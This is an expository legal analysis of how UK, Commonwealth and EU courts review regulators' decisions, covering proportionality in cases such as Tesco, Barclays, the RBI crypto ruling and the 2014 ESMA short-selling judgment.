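The tribunal did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis, and it gave the Commission wide discretion both in striking the balance and in choosing how to investigate. It added that the Commission might sensibly apply "double proportionality", meaning that the depth of an investigation should itself be proportionate to what is at stake. A regulator should investigate a factor more deeply when it is likely to matter a great deal to the final balance, or when the remedy is unusually intrusive, far-reaching or uncertain in its effects. The cap on supermarket growth, which had no end date, met all three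 descriptions. Double proportionality mainly tells regulators how deeply to investigate, but a tribunal that adopts it will also expect more thorough investigation when more is at stake.

The ruling was about the quality of the Commission's reasoning. The tribunal stressed that it had not found the planning test disproportionate, and that the Commission might lawfully recommend it again. It added that it might not matter whether the omitted losses came under proportionality or under the ordinary duty to consider relevant factors. This differs sharply from Denbigh High School, where the court reviewed the outcome. The Competition Commission also had to stand by the reasons in its original report, whereas the ministers in Shvidler could rely on later evidence.

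### What happened after the tribunal sent the decision back

Tesco then argued that the Commission could no longer make a new recommendation, because the Act gave it two years to publish its report and that time had run out. In a second *Tesco plc v Competition Commission* judgment (2009), the tribunal rejected that reading because a regulator that used the full two years could never correct a faulty recommendation, and the work behind its report might be wasted. The Commission offered to finish within six months.

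On 2 October 2009 the Competition Commission recommended the planning test again (*CC renews competition test recommendation*, 2009). This time it had analysed the costs and benefits, and it concluded that the benefits would substantially outweigh the costs. Its one concession was that a chain could add up to 300 square metres of grocery space to a store that had not been extended in the previous five years, because blocking such a small extension was less likely to bring in a rival.

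This result supports the tribunal's decision to send the case back. In March the Commission had argued that any figure for the benefits would be meaningless, but by October it was relying on an assessment of them. It had also identified a category of extensions that the test would have blocked without good reason. But the Commission was re-examining its own proposal, so its conclusion that it had been right in the first place is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. The recommendation also depended on ministers, who never wrote the test into the planning system.

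### Barclays and the price of convenience

The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2009) took the same approach later that year, when Barclays challenged a ban on selling payment protection insurance at the same time as a loan. This insurance covers a borrower's repayments after illness, death or job loss, and lenders usually sold it alongside the loan. The Competition Commission decided on the ban after finding that lenders faced little competition when selling the insurance to their own borrowers.

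The tribunal quashed the Competition Commission's ban on selling loan insurance at the point of sale because the Commission had ignored the convenience of arranging a loan and its insurance together. It left in place the Commission's finding that competition was weak. Like Tesco, Barclays had identified a disadvantage to consumers that the Commission had left out when it assessed proportionality.

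The tribunal also examined some of the economics, even though it was conducting judicial review. It told the Commission to reconsider its figure for the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a price change. Customers can switch banks if only one raises its price, but if every bank does, they can only pay more or do without, so fewer leave. The Commission had used the wrong kind of figure for a change that would affect the whole market. Many ordinary judges would have let the experts decide this input to the economic model.

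The Competition Commission's *Payment protection insurance market investigation* (2010) reported the results of a further year's work. Depending on the product, about 50% to 60% of customers surveyed said the ban would inconvenience them, but 30% to 36% preferred a gap before buying the insurance. For personal loans, being able to buy at once rather than call back a day later was worth about £9 a month to customers, compared with an average premium of £30.50. The Commission's modelling suggested that, without the benefits of greater competition, the ban would cut sales of insurance on unsecured personal loans by about a fifth. With those benefits included, the Commission expected customers to gain overall because lower prices would outweigh the lost convenience. Some assumptions produced a net loss for customers, but the Commission thought those assumptions unlikely.

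The Commission confirmed the ban in October 2010, more than twenty months after first announcing it. Lenders would have to wait seven days after granting a loan before offering the insurance, according to the BBC's *Payment protection insurance sale curbs approved*. Mortgage Soup's *Point-of-sale PPI prohibition confirmed* reported that the ban would not cover insurance sold with retail credit, such as a shopping account. The Commission had not made this exception in 2009, but it had since found new evidence about how willing those customers were to shop around, and it switched to other remedies for them. Barclays' challenge delayed the ban and helped to narrow it, but most of the original decision survived.

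### How hard should a specialist tribunal look?

Competition lawyers Bavasso and Friend (2010), in *Clarifying the Scope of Judicial Review in Competition Inquiries*, called 2009 an *annus horribilis* for the Commission, which lost four cases that year, including Tesco and Barclays. The other two concerned apparent bias on a panel investigating airports and the withholding of working papers from a company in a merger inquiry. The cases raised the question of whether a specialist tribunal was making judicial review stricter.

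In *British Sky Broadcasting Group plc and another v Competition Commission and another* (2010), a dispute over the broadcaster Sky's stake in its rival ITV, the Court of Appeal held that the tribunal did not have to review the Commission more intensely than an ordinary court would, because the statute required it to apply the same principles as in any other judicial review. The tribunal's expertise would help it understand the case better and work more efficiently, but did not change the question it had to answer.

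Bavasso and Friend think that ordinary judicial review is flexible enough for the tribunal to look closely all the same. If judges hold back because they know less than the regulator, then a tribunal that understands economics has less need to. They give three further reasons for close review, which would apply in any court:

- A remedy may interfere with fundamental rights. Forcing a company to sell part of its business, for instance, takes away property that the European Convention protects.
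- The regulator's case may depend on a long and uncertain chain of predictions, so that the quality of the evidence matters more than usual.
- A remedy may be especially intrusive, uncertain or wide-ranging, which is the point of double proportionality.

Double proportionality has been traced back to the EU's Fedesa ruling of 1990. But the passage quoted in support sets out only the ordinary proportionality test and does not cover how deeply a regulator must investigate. The tribunal's advice on that subject was new in the Tesco case.

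There are also good reasons for lighter review. A regulator designing a remedy has to predict how companies and customers will behave under rules that do not yet exist. Bavasso and Friend ask whether regulators can realistically give a detailed account of costs and benefits for every part of a package. A well-funded company can nearly always find some effect that the regulator failed to analyse. While the company challenges the remedy, the harm it was meant to stop continues. The Barclays ruling made customers who might have been offered cheaper insurance wait an extra year for the ban.

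The tribunal partly met this concern by asking whether an omission could have affected the decision. It ignored trivial gaps, read the Commission's report as a whole, and let most of the Commission's findings stand. In both cases the missing factor was also a disadvantage to the consumers the remedy was supposed to help, so a regulator charged with protecting consumers could hardly treat it as minor.

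### Lumsdon and the advocates' scheme

In Lumsdon (2015), the Supreme Court decided for itself whether a regulator's decision was proportionate. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers in England and Wales, had approved a scheme under which judges would assess the competence of advocates in criminal cases. Advocates would need accreditation to take on work at each level of difficulty. Four barristers argued that the scheme disproportionately restricted their freedom to provide services, which EU law then protected.

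Lord Reed and Lord Toulson held that the court had to decide whether the scheme was proportionate, not just whether the board had been manifestly wrong. The justices still gave weight to the board's expertise and upheld the scheme.

The barristers in Lumsdon were in a better legal position than Tesco had been, because they could ask the court to assess proportionality itself and not just check that the regulator had done so. They still lost, whereas Tesco won under the more restrained approach because the Commission's analysis had a gap. A strict test does not help a challenger much if the regulator has done the necessary analysis and the court finds the result justified.

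### Why Parliament chooses one form of challenge over another

Parliament can largely decide how closely courts check a regulator by choosing what kind of challenge to allow. Under the Competition Act 1998, a company fined for joining a cartel can bring a merits appeal. For mergers and market investigations, the Enterprise Act 2002 allows only judicial review, so the tribunal could send the supermarket test back but could not redesign it.

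The Communications Act 2003 gave telecoms companies a merits appeal against many of Ofcom's decisions, including price controls. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required the Competition Appeal Tribunal to apply judicial review principles instead. While EU telecoms law still applied in the UK, it limited the effect of this change by requiring appeal bodies to take due account of the merits.

Supporters of the change argued that merits appeals had become a second round of regulation, in which a large operator could commission new expert evidence and reargue the whole case before the tribunal after Ofcom had made its decision. Such appeals were slow and expensive, and they favoured companies that could afford them and stood to gain from delay. They could also lead a regulator to choose a weak rule that nobody would challenge over a better one that it would have to defend for a year.

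Telecoms companies objected that a mistaken price control can move very large sums between firms, and that judicial review may leave the mistake in place. The objection is stronger when the regulator is independent, because no minister can reverse the decision. It is strongest where the tribunal has the expertise to find the right answer, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal had built up experience in telecoms pricing, among other fields.

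In the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, Parliament made the form of challenge depend on the type of decision. The Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which replaced the Competition Commission and the Office of Fair Trading in 2014, designate a very large technology company as having "strategic market status" and set rules for how it treats its users and competitors. The CMA has designated Apple and Google. Companies can challenge most decisions under this regime only on judicial review principles, but they can appeal on the merits against a fine, which can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

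One argument for the split is that a fine punishes past conduct. The tribunal has to consider what a company did and what penalty it deserves, which resembles courts' everyday work, and a penalty on that scale calls for a full hearing. A rule about how an app store must treat developers governs future conduct. It is based on predictions and needs to take effect before the market changes. A merits appeal might take so long that the rule would be out of date by the time the tribunal approved it.

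Critics in the House of Lords feared that a company appealing against a fine would use the appeal to challenge the finding that it had broken the rules. Merits appeals would then gradually spread to decisions Parliament had meant to protect from them. Peers voted to put fines under judicial review as well, but the House of Commons restored the merits appeal and the Lords gave way.

The two Houses also disagreed about proportionality. The Act allows the CMA to impose a conduct rule on a designated company only if the CMA considers the rule proportionate. Ministers added this requirement during the bill's passage and saw it as a safeguard against excessive rules. Peers tried to remove it because they thought it would give technology companies another ground for litigation. The requirement probably changed less than either side suggested, because the Competition Commission had already accepted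 a duty to act proportionately under its own guidelines, and a company whose property rights are at stake can rely on the Human Rights Act.

The duty leaves the tribunal with a choice about how to enforce it. The Act refers to what the CMA considers proportionate and limits the tribunal to judicial review principles, so the natural reading is that the tribunal should check whether the CMA made a proper assessment and reached a conclusion that was open to it, as in Tesco. A company that also claims a breach of its Convention rights can ask the tribunal to decide for itself whether the rule is proportionate, so the tribunal could apply both kinds of review to the same rule in one case.

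## How have other Commonwealth courts reviewed regulators?

Most Commonwealth countries inherited English administrative law, including Wednesbury, and then adapted it to their own constitutions. India's Supreme Court has used proportionality to set aside an order of the country's central bank. New Zealand's Supreme Court has told judges to intervene in an expert economic regulator's decisions only in extreme cases. Courts in Canada, Australia and South Africa have adopted other approaches.

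### The Reserve Bank of India and the crypto exchanges

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, ordered the banks it regulates to stop serving anyone who dealt in cryptocurrencies and gave them three months to end existing relationships. People could still legally trade cryptocurrencies directly with one another, but the online exchanges, where customers bought and sold them for rupees, could hardly operate without bank accounts. An industry association and several exchange companies, with their shareholders, challenged the order in *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India* (2020), which the Supreme Court of India decided.

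India's constitution gives citizens a right to carry on a trade or business, subject to reasonable restrictions in the public interest. The RBI objected that companies are not citizens, but the court let the claim proceed because shareholders had joined it. People who traded cryptocurrencies as a hobby could not rely on the right. Professional traders still had other ways to trade, so only the exchanges faced going out of business.

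The RBI won most of the legal arguments. The court accepted that it had very wide powers and could use them before any harm occurred. Three exchanges alone had about 1.7 million verified users, and the judges said they could not lightly overturn a central bank's decision to cut off what it saw as a growing parallel economy. They still required the order to be proportionate, and took a four-stage test from an earlier Indian case. They also discussed Bank Mellat at length, because the UK Treasury had likewise cut a business off from the financial system. But they said they need not go as far as the British majority.

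On necessity, the court found that the RBI had not considered milder measures before it issued the order. One exchange company had proposed several, including electronic identity checks, minimum capital and insurance. In August 2019 the judges ordered the RBI to reply to the challengers' proposals, and it explained why each of these safeguards would be inadequate. The judges chose not to examine those explanations closely. They thus let the RBI supply missing reasoning during the case, which the Competition Appeal Tribunal had refused to let the Competition Commission do in Tesco.

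The court set the order aside because the RBI had no evidence of harm to the banks. In five years or more, the RBI had not found that any institution it regulated had suffered from dealing with an exchange. The judges wanted "at least some semblance of any damage". The RBI did cite a bitcoin fraud worth 20 billion rupees, but the victims were consumers, and the court held that the RBI's proper concern was with the institutions it regulated. The government's indecision also counted against the order. An official committee had proposed allowing trading on recognised exchanges, and within a year it recommended a total ban. Neither proposal had become law, and the court would not accept that the RBI could meanwhile nearly destroy a lawful industry.

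This reasoning does not fit easily into the four stages. The judges did not find that a milder measure would have worked, and they never expressly weighed the order's benefits against its costs. Their point about evidence fits best at the balancing stage, since a court has little to weigh against the loss of an industry if nobody can show what harm the order prevents. That point also conflicts with their acceptance that the RBI could act early, because a regulator that acts early enough will have no past damage to show. They did not say whether a well-supported forecast of damage would have been enough.

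### Later challenges to the RBI

The Supreme Court has since applied the same test much less strictly. In November 2016 the Indian government withdrew all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which it said would combat counterfeiting, untaxed wealth and terrorist funding. Challengers relied on the crypto ruling to argue that the government should first have looked for a less harmful method. In January 2023 the Supreme Court of India (2023) upheld the withdrawal by four votes to one. The majority applied all four stages of the test, but on necessity it held that the choice of measure was "exclusively within the domain of the experts" and that judges would interfere only if it was palpably arbitrary. Justice Ramasubramanian, who had written the crypto judgment, was in the majority.

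The government made that decision, although the RBI's board had formally recommended it, so the case is only partly about a central bank. Justice Nagarathna, dissenting, thought the law required the proposal to come from the RBI. In her view, the RBI had acted at the government's request and had given no independent opinion. If she was right, the majority deferred to an expert judgement that the RBI had not made.

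The lower courts have also upheld the RBI's own measures. In *Lotus Pay Solutions Pvt Ltd. v. Union of India* (2022), the Delhi High Court upheld RBI rules for companies that collect customers' payments and pass them on to merchants. The rules required these companies to obtain the RBI's authorisation, keep customers' money in protected accounts and have a minimum net worth of 150 million rupees, rising to 250 million. *Delhi HC Upholds RBI's Guidelines For Payment Aggregators* (2022), an article by the Indian law firm Ikigai Law, explains that the RBI had first proposed a minimum of one billion rupees and cut it after consultation. The court took this as a sign that the RBI had thought about the figure. The article presents the RBI's use of its power as proportionate, but by its account the judges mostly asked whether each requirement was reasonable.

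When the owners of a sports stadium challenged the RBI's rules on troubled loans, the Bombay High Court looked for arbitrariness or bad faith and found neither, as Singhania (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Upholds RBI's 2019 Stressed Assets Framework, Finds No Arbitrariness*. It did not use proportionality. The crypto exchanges, by contrast, had faced the near-total loss of their business and could point to an obvious gap in the RBI's evidence.

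### One rupee for a dropped call

Four years before the crypto ruling, the Supreme Court of India struck down a much smaller measure for different reasons in *Cellular Operators Association of India v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* (2016). In October 2015, after frequent customer complaints about dropped calls, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) had ordered mobile companies to credit the caller with one rupee for each dropped call, up to three a day, from the start of 2016. The court held that the rule was arbitrary and an unreasonable restriction on the companies' right to do business.

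TRAI had justified the rule by saying that dropped calls were the companies' fault. A month after making it, TRAI published a technical paper that attributed 36.9% of dropped calls to customers. The judges criticised TRAI for not reconsidering the rule before it took effect. Another TRAI rule, dating from 2009, allowed companies to drop an average of 2% of calls each month. Nearly all the companies in the case met that standard, so they would have had to pay for a level of service that TRAI accepted. The Attorney General replied that a company could meet the average even if calls dropped constantly in some areas. That seems a sensible reason to compensate individual callers, but he gave the court no facts showing that such areas existed.

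The judges' reading of the rule was less convincing. The rule defined a dropped call as one cut off by a cause within the company's network. The Attorney General asked the judges to read it as covering only drops that were the company's fault, but they refused because they thought this would add an exception that TRAI had not written. The definition arguably contained that exception already.

The judges also rejected an argument that the payments were tiny compared with the companies' profits. They reasoned that a rule could not be lawful for a profitable company and unlawful for one making losses. Under the four-stage test, the small burden would have helped TRAI at the balancing stage.

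Before it acted, TRAI consulted by taking comments from 11 mobile companies and 518 individual consumers and holding an open meeting. But it never explained why it rejected the companies' argument that many dropped calls were beyond their control. The Act that governs TRAI requires it to be transparent, and the court read this as a duty to explain its decisions. The court quoted Coughlan, the English care-home case, in which the judges also said that a public body must conscientiously consider the results of a consultation. It urged India's parliament to require every body that makes rules to consult and give reasons, as US agencies must.

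This part of the ruling may not apply to every regulator. *Guest Post by Bhargavi Zaveri and Smriti Parsheera* points out that the laws governing the RBI and India's securities regulator contain no specific duty to be transparent. It describes the court's approach to transparency as narrow and calls for a single law on how all Indian regulators should operate.

### Canada: reasonableness and Charter rights

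Canadian judges pay particular attention to a decision-maker's reasons. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living under false names. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate, because Canadian law denies citizenship by birth to the children of diplomats and other "employees" of a foreign government. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Canada held that decision unreasonable. The rule's context suggested that it applied only to people with diplomatic privileges and immunities, and the registrar had not explained why it should also cover undercover agents who had none.

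In Vavilov, the Supreme Court of Canada restated the law of judicial review. Judges now presume that they should review a decision only for reasonableness, even when it turns on the meaning of the regulator's own statute. They start from the regulator's reasons and check that the logic is coherent and that the facts and the law justify the result. They decide the question themselves only in limited cases, such as when it is constitutional or when the legislature has provided an appeal to the courts. The companion case, Bell Canada, was such an appeal. Canada's broadcasting regulator had ordered that Canadian viewers of the Super Bowl be shown the American advertisements instead of Canadian replacements. The judges interpreted the statute themselves and held that the regulator had no power to make the order.

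When a law limits a right in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution since 1982, courts apply a full proportionality test from Oakes (1986), which Lord Reed later drew on in Bank Mellat. For decisions by officials and regulators, the Supreme Court adopted a looser approach in Doré (2012), where a professional regulator had disciplined a Quebec lawyer for writing an insulting letter to a judge. The court asked whether the regulator had struck a proportionate balance between the lawyer's freedom of expression and the aims of its statute. It reviewed that balance for reasonableness and ruled against the lawyer.

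The two Trinity Western cases in 2018 showed how much discretion Doré can leave a regulator. Trinity Western, an evangelical Christian university, planned a law school and required all students to sign a covenant that forbade sex outside marriage between a man and a woman. The law societies of British Columbia and Ontario, which regulate lawyers, refused to approve the school because the covenant would deter gay and lesbian students. The Supreme Court upheld both refusals by seven to two. The majority thought the refusals limited religious freedom only slightly, because a compulsory covenant was not essential to studying law in a Christian environment.

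British Columbia's law society had given no formal reasons. Its governing board had adopted the result of a vote by its members. The majority accepted this because the board's earlier debates showed that it had considered the competing interests. The dissenting judges replied that a law society's job was to check whether graduates were fit to practise. They also thought Doré made it too easy to limit a Charter right without proper justification. The majority's willingness to uphold a decision without formal reasons is hard to reconcile with Vavilov, which the court decided eighteen months later. But decision-makers do not always win under Doré. In 2023 the court used it to overturn a minister's refusal to admit several children to French-language schools in the Northwest Territories.

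### Australia: no deference on law, and a tribunal for the merits

Australian judges do not defer to regulators on questions of law. In Enfield (2000), a company wanted to build a liquid waste treatment plant in Adelaide. A planning commission needed the local council's agreement to approve the plant if it was a "special industry", a category for works likely to cause offensive emissions. The High Court, Australia's highest court, held that judges must decide for themselves whether the plant fell into that category. They could give weight to the commission's view, but did not have to accept it. The court considered and rejected Chevron deference more than twenty years before the US Supreme Court abandoned it. Willis attributes the Australian position to the country's firm constitutional commitment to judicial independence.

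Australian courts review matters of judgement by asking whether the decision was unreasonable. In the leading case, Li (2013), an immigration tribunal had refused to postpone its decision while a visa applicant waited for a corrected assessment of her skills as a cook. The High Court held the refusal unreasonable. Three of the judges said that a decision could be unreasonable without being absurd, if it lacked "an evident and intelligible justification". They added that an obviously disproportionate response might be one sign of unreasonableness. This gives proportionality a role in Australian administrative law without making it a separate test.

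Australia also allows a tribunal to review the merits of many regulators' decisions. The eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, can order a platform to remove material that abuses an adult. In 2024 the Commissioner ordered X to remove a post in which Chris Elston, a Canadian campaigner, insulted a transgender Australian who had been chosen for a World Health Organization panel. Elston and X went to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considered the evidence afresh and set the order aside in July 2025. The tribunal accepted that the post was offensive, but it was not satisfied that an ordinary reasonable person would think Elston probably intended to cause serious harm, as the statute also required.

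The tribunal could apply the statutory conditions itself, so it did not need a proportionality test to reach this result. A court on judicial review would have asked whether the Commissioner could reasonably have been satisfied that the post met those conditions, and might well have let the order stand.

### New Zealand: Unison Networks

New Zealand's Commerce Commission had to set price thresholds for local electricity networks, which are monopolies. A network that breached its threshold risked an investigation and, after that, price control. The Commission set a threshold that required companies to keep to their existing prices. In Unison Networks (2007), one company argued that this threshold was unlawful because it would not identify the networks that needed investigating, and so did not serve the statute's purpose of making electricity markets efficient.

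The Supreme Court ruled against the company. It agreed that a public body must use its powers for the purposes Parliament intended, but said judges are unlikely to intervene when Parliament gives an expert body a broad power to pursue broad economic objectives. They will do so only if the body acts in bad faith, materially misapplies the law, or uses the power in a way that cannot rationally come within the statute's purpose.

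Willis regards the case as New Zealand's counterpart to South Yorkshire Transport. He objects that the court assumed the Commission had used its expertise, although telling monopolies to keep charging their existing prices requires no economic expertise. Lower courts have often cited the decision, and he thinks they have made economic regulators' choices almost unreviewable. Philip Joseph, a leading New Zealand public law scholar, sees the case as orthodox because it confirms that powers have limits. Willis replies that Joseph considers only the principle the court announced, not how little effect it had.

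His account of the thresholds is simplified, as he acknowledges. The Commission made two decisions, and only the first was an interim freeze. The second was based on economic policy, though it still started from existing prices. The thresholds also decided only which companies the Commission might investigate, which may justify a cruder method than a final price control would. These points make the result easier to defend, but they don't answer his objection to a general rule that covers any expert body with a broad economic mandate.

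Willis also argues that even Canadian courts, which accept deference in principle, would have scrutinised the Commission more closely. He cites Bell Canada and a 2006 case in which the Supreme Court of Canada decided for itself whether an energy regulator could control the proceeds of a utility's sale. The comparison with Bell Canada is weaker than it looks because the judges there were hearing a statutory appeal. On an ordinary judicial review, they would have had to start from the regulator's own interpretation under Vavilov.

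### South Africa: Bato Star

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to administrative action that is lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair. In Bato Star (2004), a fishing company challenged its share of the national hake quota while the government was trying to open the industry to people whom apartheid had excluded. The statute on judicial review used words close to Wednesbury, but the Constitutional Court read them in light of the constitutional right and asked whether a reasonable decision-maker could have reached the decision. This depended on factors such as the official's expertise, the reasons given and the effect on people's lives. Justice O'Regan said that judges should respect an expert's choice among several ways of reaching a goal, but should not approve an unreasonable decision merely because the subject was complex. The company lost. The Court's reasoning also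 applies to independent regulators, although the quota came from a government department.

### Why the results differ

A bill of rights helps a company only if it protects the interest at stake. India's constitution protects the freedom to do business, which gave the crypto exchanges and the mobile companies a constitutional claim. Canada's Charter does not protect property or commercial freedom as such, so a company with a purely financial complaint usually has to rely on Vavilov, but Trinity Western could invoke religious freedom. New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act does not protect property either, and Australia has no national bill of rights. If a New Zealand exchange lost its bank accounts as the Indian ones did, it would probably have to show that the central bank acted irrationally or outside its powers.

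Commonwealth courts give different weight to a regulator's status. Indian judges speak of the RBI's special place in the economy, and the New Zealand court relied on the Commerce Commission's expertise. In Vavilov, the Canadian court based deference mainly on the legislature's choice to give the decision to someone other than a judge, so an appeal clause can remove deference however expert the regulator is. Australian courts allow a regulator's expertise to inform their reading of the law but not to replace it. Courts rarely give much weight to independence from ministers alone. The clearest exception is Justice Nagarathna's dissent, which found the withdrawal of the banknotes unlawful partly because the RBI had not formed its own view.

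Courts also differ in the reasons they demand from regulators. TRAI lost partly because it left a serious objection unanswered, and the Canadian registrar lost because she had not justified her reading of the law. British Columbia's law society won without giving formal reasons, and the RBI could explain why it rejected the alternatives more than a year after it acted. The RBI probably could not have revived its order with better reasons alone, because it also needed evidence that the exchanges had harmed a bank.

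## What did the 2014 ESMA ruling decide about agency powers?

In January 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU could lawfully give the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), its financial markets regulator, an emergency power to ban short selling in every member state. The case, United Kingdom v Parliament and Council (C-270/12), is about how much power an EU agency may have and is not an example of proportionality review. The UK sued in May 2012, before ESMA could use the power, so the judges had no ban to assess. The case still bears on proportionality because the judges upheld the power because of its conditions, one of which requires ESMA to weigh a measure's harm to markets against its benefits.

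The EU's treaties set up institutions such as the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, and the Council, where national ministers meet. EU lawmakers create agencies through ordinary legislation, as they did with ESMA in 2010. No treaty article sets out what powers an agency may have, so the Court has had to work out the limits.

### Short selling and Article 28

A short seller sells shares she does not own, typically borrowed ones, and hopes to buy them back later for less. For example, she might borrow 1,000 shares and sell them at €10 each. If the price falls to €7, she buys 1,000 shares for €7,000, returns them to the lender and keeps €3,000, less the cost of borrowing. If the price rises to €14, she loses €4,000.

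Short selling can make prices more accurate, because it lets people who think a company is overvalued act on that belief. In a panic, it can also speed up a fall. Banks are especially exposed, since a collapsing share price may frighten their lenders. During the financial crisis, national regulators banned short selling at different times and on different terms. The EU responded in 2012 with the Short Selling Regulation, which leaves most emergency decisions to national regulators. However, Article 28 lets ESMA make investors disclose their short positions, or restrict or ban the trades, and its measures override national ones.

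The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), a press release, lists the main limits on this power:

- There must be a threat to the orderly functioning of financial markets or to the stability of the financial system, with effects across borders.
- National regulators must have failed to act, or their measures must have proved inadequate.
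- ESMA must consider how far its measure would deal with the threat or help national regulators to monitor it.
- The measure must not create a risk of regulatory arbitrage, where traders move their business to escape a rule.
- It must not harm the efficiency of markets, for instance by making shares harder to trade, in a way that is "disproportionate to the benefits".
- ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system as a whole, and notify the national regulators concerned.
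- ESMA must review the measure at least every three months.

ESMA first used Article 28 in March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the Covid pandemic. It lowered the threshold at which investors had to report short positions from 0.2% to 0.1% of a company's share capital, and left bans to national regulators.

### Meroni and Romano

The UK's main argument rested on a 1958 judgment, Meroni v High Authority. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Its executive, the High Authority, left the running of the scheme to two bodies set up in Brussels under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won.

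The Court held that the High Authority could delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if judges could check their use against objective criteria. It could not delegate a discretion wide enough for the recipient to make economic policy, because the recipient's choices would then replace the High Authority's. The High Authority had kept the right to veto the Brussels bodies' decisions, but the Court did not think this was enough to keep it responsible for them. The bodies were also not subject to duties that applied to the High Authority, such as giving reasons and answering to the Court.

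These limits, known as the Meroni doctrine, depend on what EU lawyers call institutional balance. The treaties divide power among particular institutions, and the Court regarded that division as a protection for the people and companies subject to their decisions. Letting a body outside those institutions make policy weakens that protection.

Romano (1981) added a second limit. Giuseppe Romano, an Italian drawing a Belgian pension, disputed the exchange rate used to calculate his pension, which was set by a committee that coordinated social security for migrant workers. The Court held that the legislature could not empower such a committee to adopt "acts having the force of law". Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, reads this as confining agencies to non-binding decisions. A ban on a whole class of trades seemed to breach both judgments, since ESMA would have to make a difficult economic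 choice and impose it on everyone in the market.

### The UK's four arguments

The UK argued that Article 28 gave ESMA very broad political discretion, contrary to Meroni. The Court held that Article 28 gave ESMA no power beyond the framework of its founding law and set sufficiently detailed conditions on its use. It found ESMA's powers "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review". The Court also distinguished ESMA from the Brussels bodies in Meroni because ESMA was created by the EU legislature rather than under private law.

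The Court relied on changes made by the Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, when it addressed Romano. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* explains that two treaty articles now provide for court challenges to agencies' "acts of general application", meaning rules that apply to everyone in a given situation. The Court inferred from this that agencies may adopt such acts. A comment on the case, *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019), concludes that the Court superseded Romano.

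The UK next argued that the treaties already listed who could receive delegated powers. Article 290 lets the legislature empower the Commission to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law, and Article 291 covers powers to implement EU law, which normally go to the Commission. Neither mentions agencies. The Court held that the two articles are not exhaustive, because other treaty articles let people challenge agencies' binding acts, which implies that agencies can adopt them. It added that ESMA's power required specialist expertise and belonged to a wider set of rules for protecting financial stability. The inference from the other articles is sound, but it does not settle how much discretion agencies' binding acts may involve.

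The EU had passed the regulation under Article 114, which allows it to harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market. The UK's last argument was that a power to take decisions binding individual traders was not harmonisation. The Court answered that the legislature may choose how to harmonise, especially in technical fields. The legislature may set up an expert body, and may provide for individual decisions where common rules alone would not keep the market unified.

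On this point the Court rejected the advice of Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, whose role was to give the judges an independent opinion before they decided. In September 2013 he had advised them to annul Article 28. He did not think it breached Meroni or Romano, but he objected that ESMA would replace a national regulator's decision with its own, which he did not regard as harmonisation. He thought the EU should have used Article 352, which covers cases where the treaties provide no specific power but requires every government to agree. That would have given the UK a veto, whereas a majority of governments could outvote it under Article 114. European Law Blog suggests that the UK was more worried about its financial industry than about the constitutional balance of powers.

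### Conditions that a court can check

Several conditions in Article 28 resemble stages of a proportionality test. ESMA must consider how far its measure would deal with the threat, which is close to the suitability stage. It can act only where national regulators have not dealt with the problem, and it must keep reviewing its measures. These duties limit when it acts and for how long, but they do not expressly require it to choose the mildest measure that would work. The rule against disproportionate harm to markets is a version of the balancing stage.

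Suppose that bank shares in four countries lose a third of their value in a week. Two national regulators ban short selling of bank shares, but the fall continues. ESMA then bans short selling of all shares across the EU for three months, and an investment fund sues. The fund could argue that the national bans had not had time to work, and that banning short sales of supermarket shares does little for banks while making supermarket shares harder to trade. Both arguments have a basis in Article 28, but the EU courts would probably review ESMA's economic judgement only for manifest error.

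UK and Commonwealth courts usually accept a regulator's powers and review how it used them, even when the statute is as vague as the one in South Yorkshire Transport. Under Meroni, an EU law could itself be invalid if it gave an agency discretion so vague that judges had no standard for reviewing its decisions. The same limit would apply to an EU body with power over AI.

The Court of Justice checked that Article 28 contained suitable conditions, but not how much they would restrain ESMA in practice. One condition, that ESMA avoid harm "disproportionate to the benefits", requires it to estimate both the harm and the benefits during a crisis, when the evidence is poor. If judges accept nearly any estimate, ESMA will have wide discretion even though courts can in theory review whether it met the condition.

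### Did the Court loosen Meroni?

Many commentators thought the 2014 ESMA ruling made room for broader agency powers. A client alert on Mondaq (2014), a website that republishes law firms' articles, warned that the judgment could encourage the EU to transfer more powers to its agencies and could limit oversight of them. The barrister Paul Stanley, in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, saw the judgment as unequivocal support for an expansive view of what the EU may do.

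Simoncini argues that the Court has weakened the Meroni doctrine without clearly replacing it. The 1958 judgment prohibited wide discretion, while the 2014 judgment accepts "some margin" of discretion where the work needs a high degree of expertise. She does not object to agencies having discretion, but she criticises the Court for still relying on a division between political decisions, which agencies may not take, and technical ones, which they may. Complex technical assessments often include value judgements. The decision to ban short selling, for example, depends partly on how much ease of trading ESMA is prepared to sacrifice for stability, which economics alone cannot settle.

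The usual reply is that modern agencies face checks that the Brussels bodies in Meroni did not. ESMA works under a public statute, and anyone directly and individually affected by one of its binding decisions can ask the EU courts to annul it. This answers the concern in Meroni about a lack of judicial supervision. It is a weaker answer to the concern about institutional balance, because judges can annul an unlawful ban but are not politically responsible for bans that are lawful. Defenders of the ruling can answer that the legislature took that responsibility when it wrote the conditions for using the power. This is convincing where the conditions settle the main policy choices, but less so where they only name the interests that the agency must weigh.

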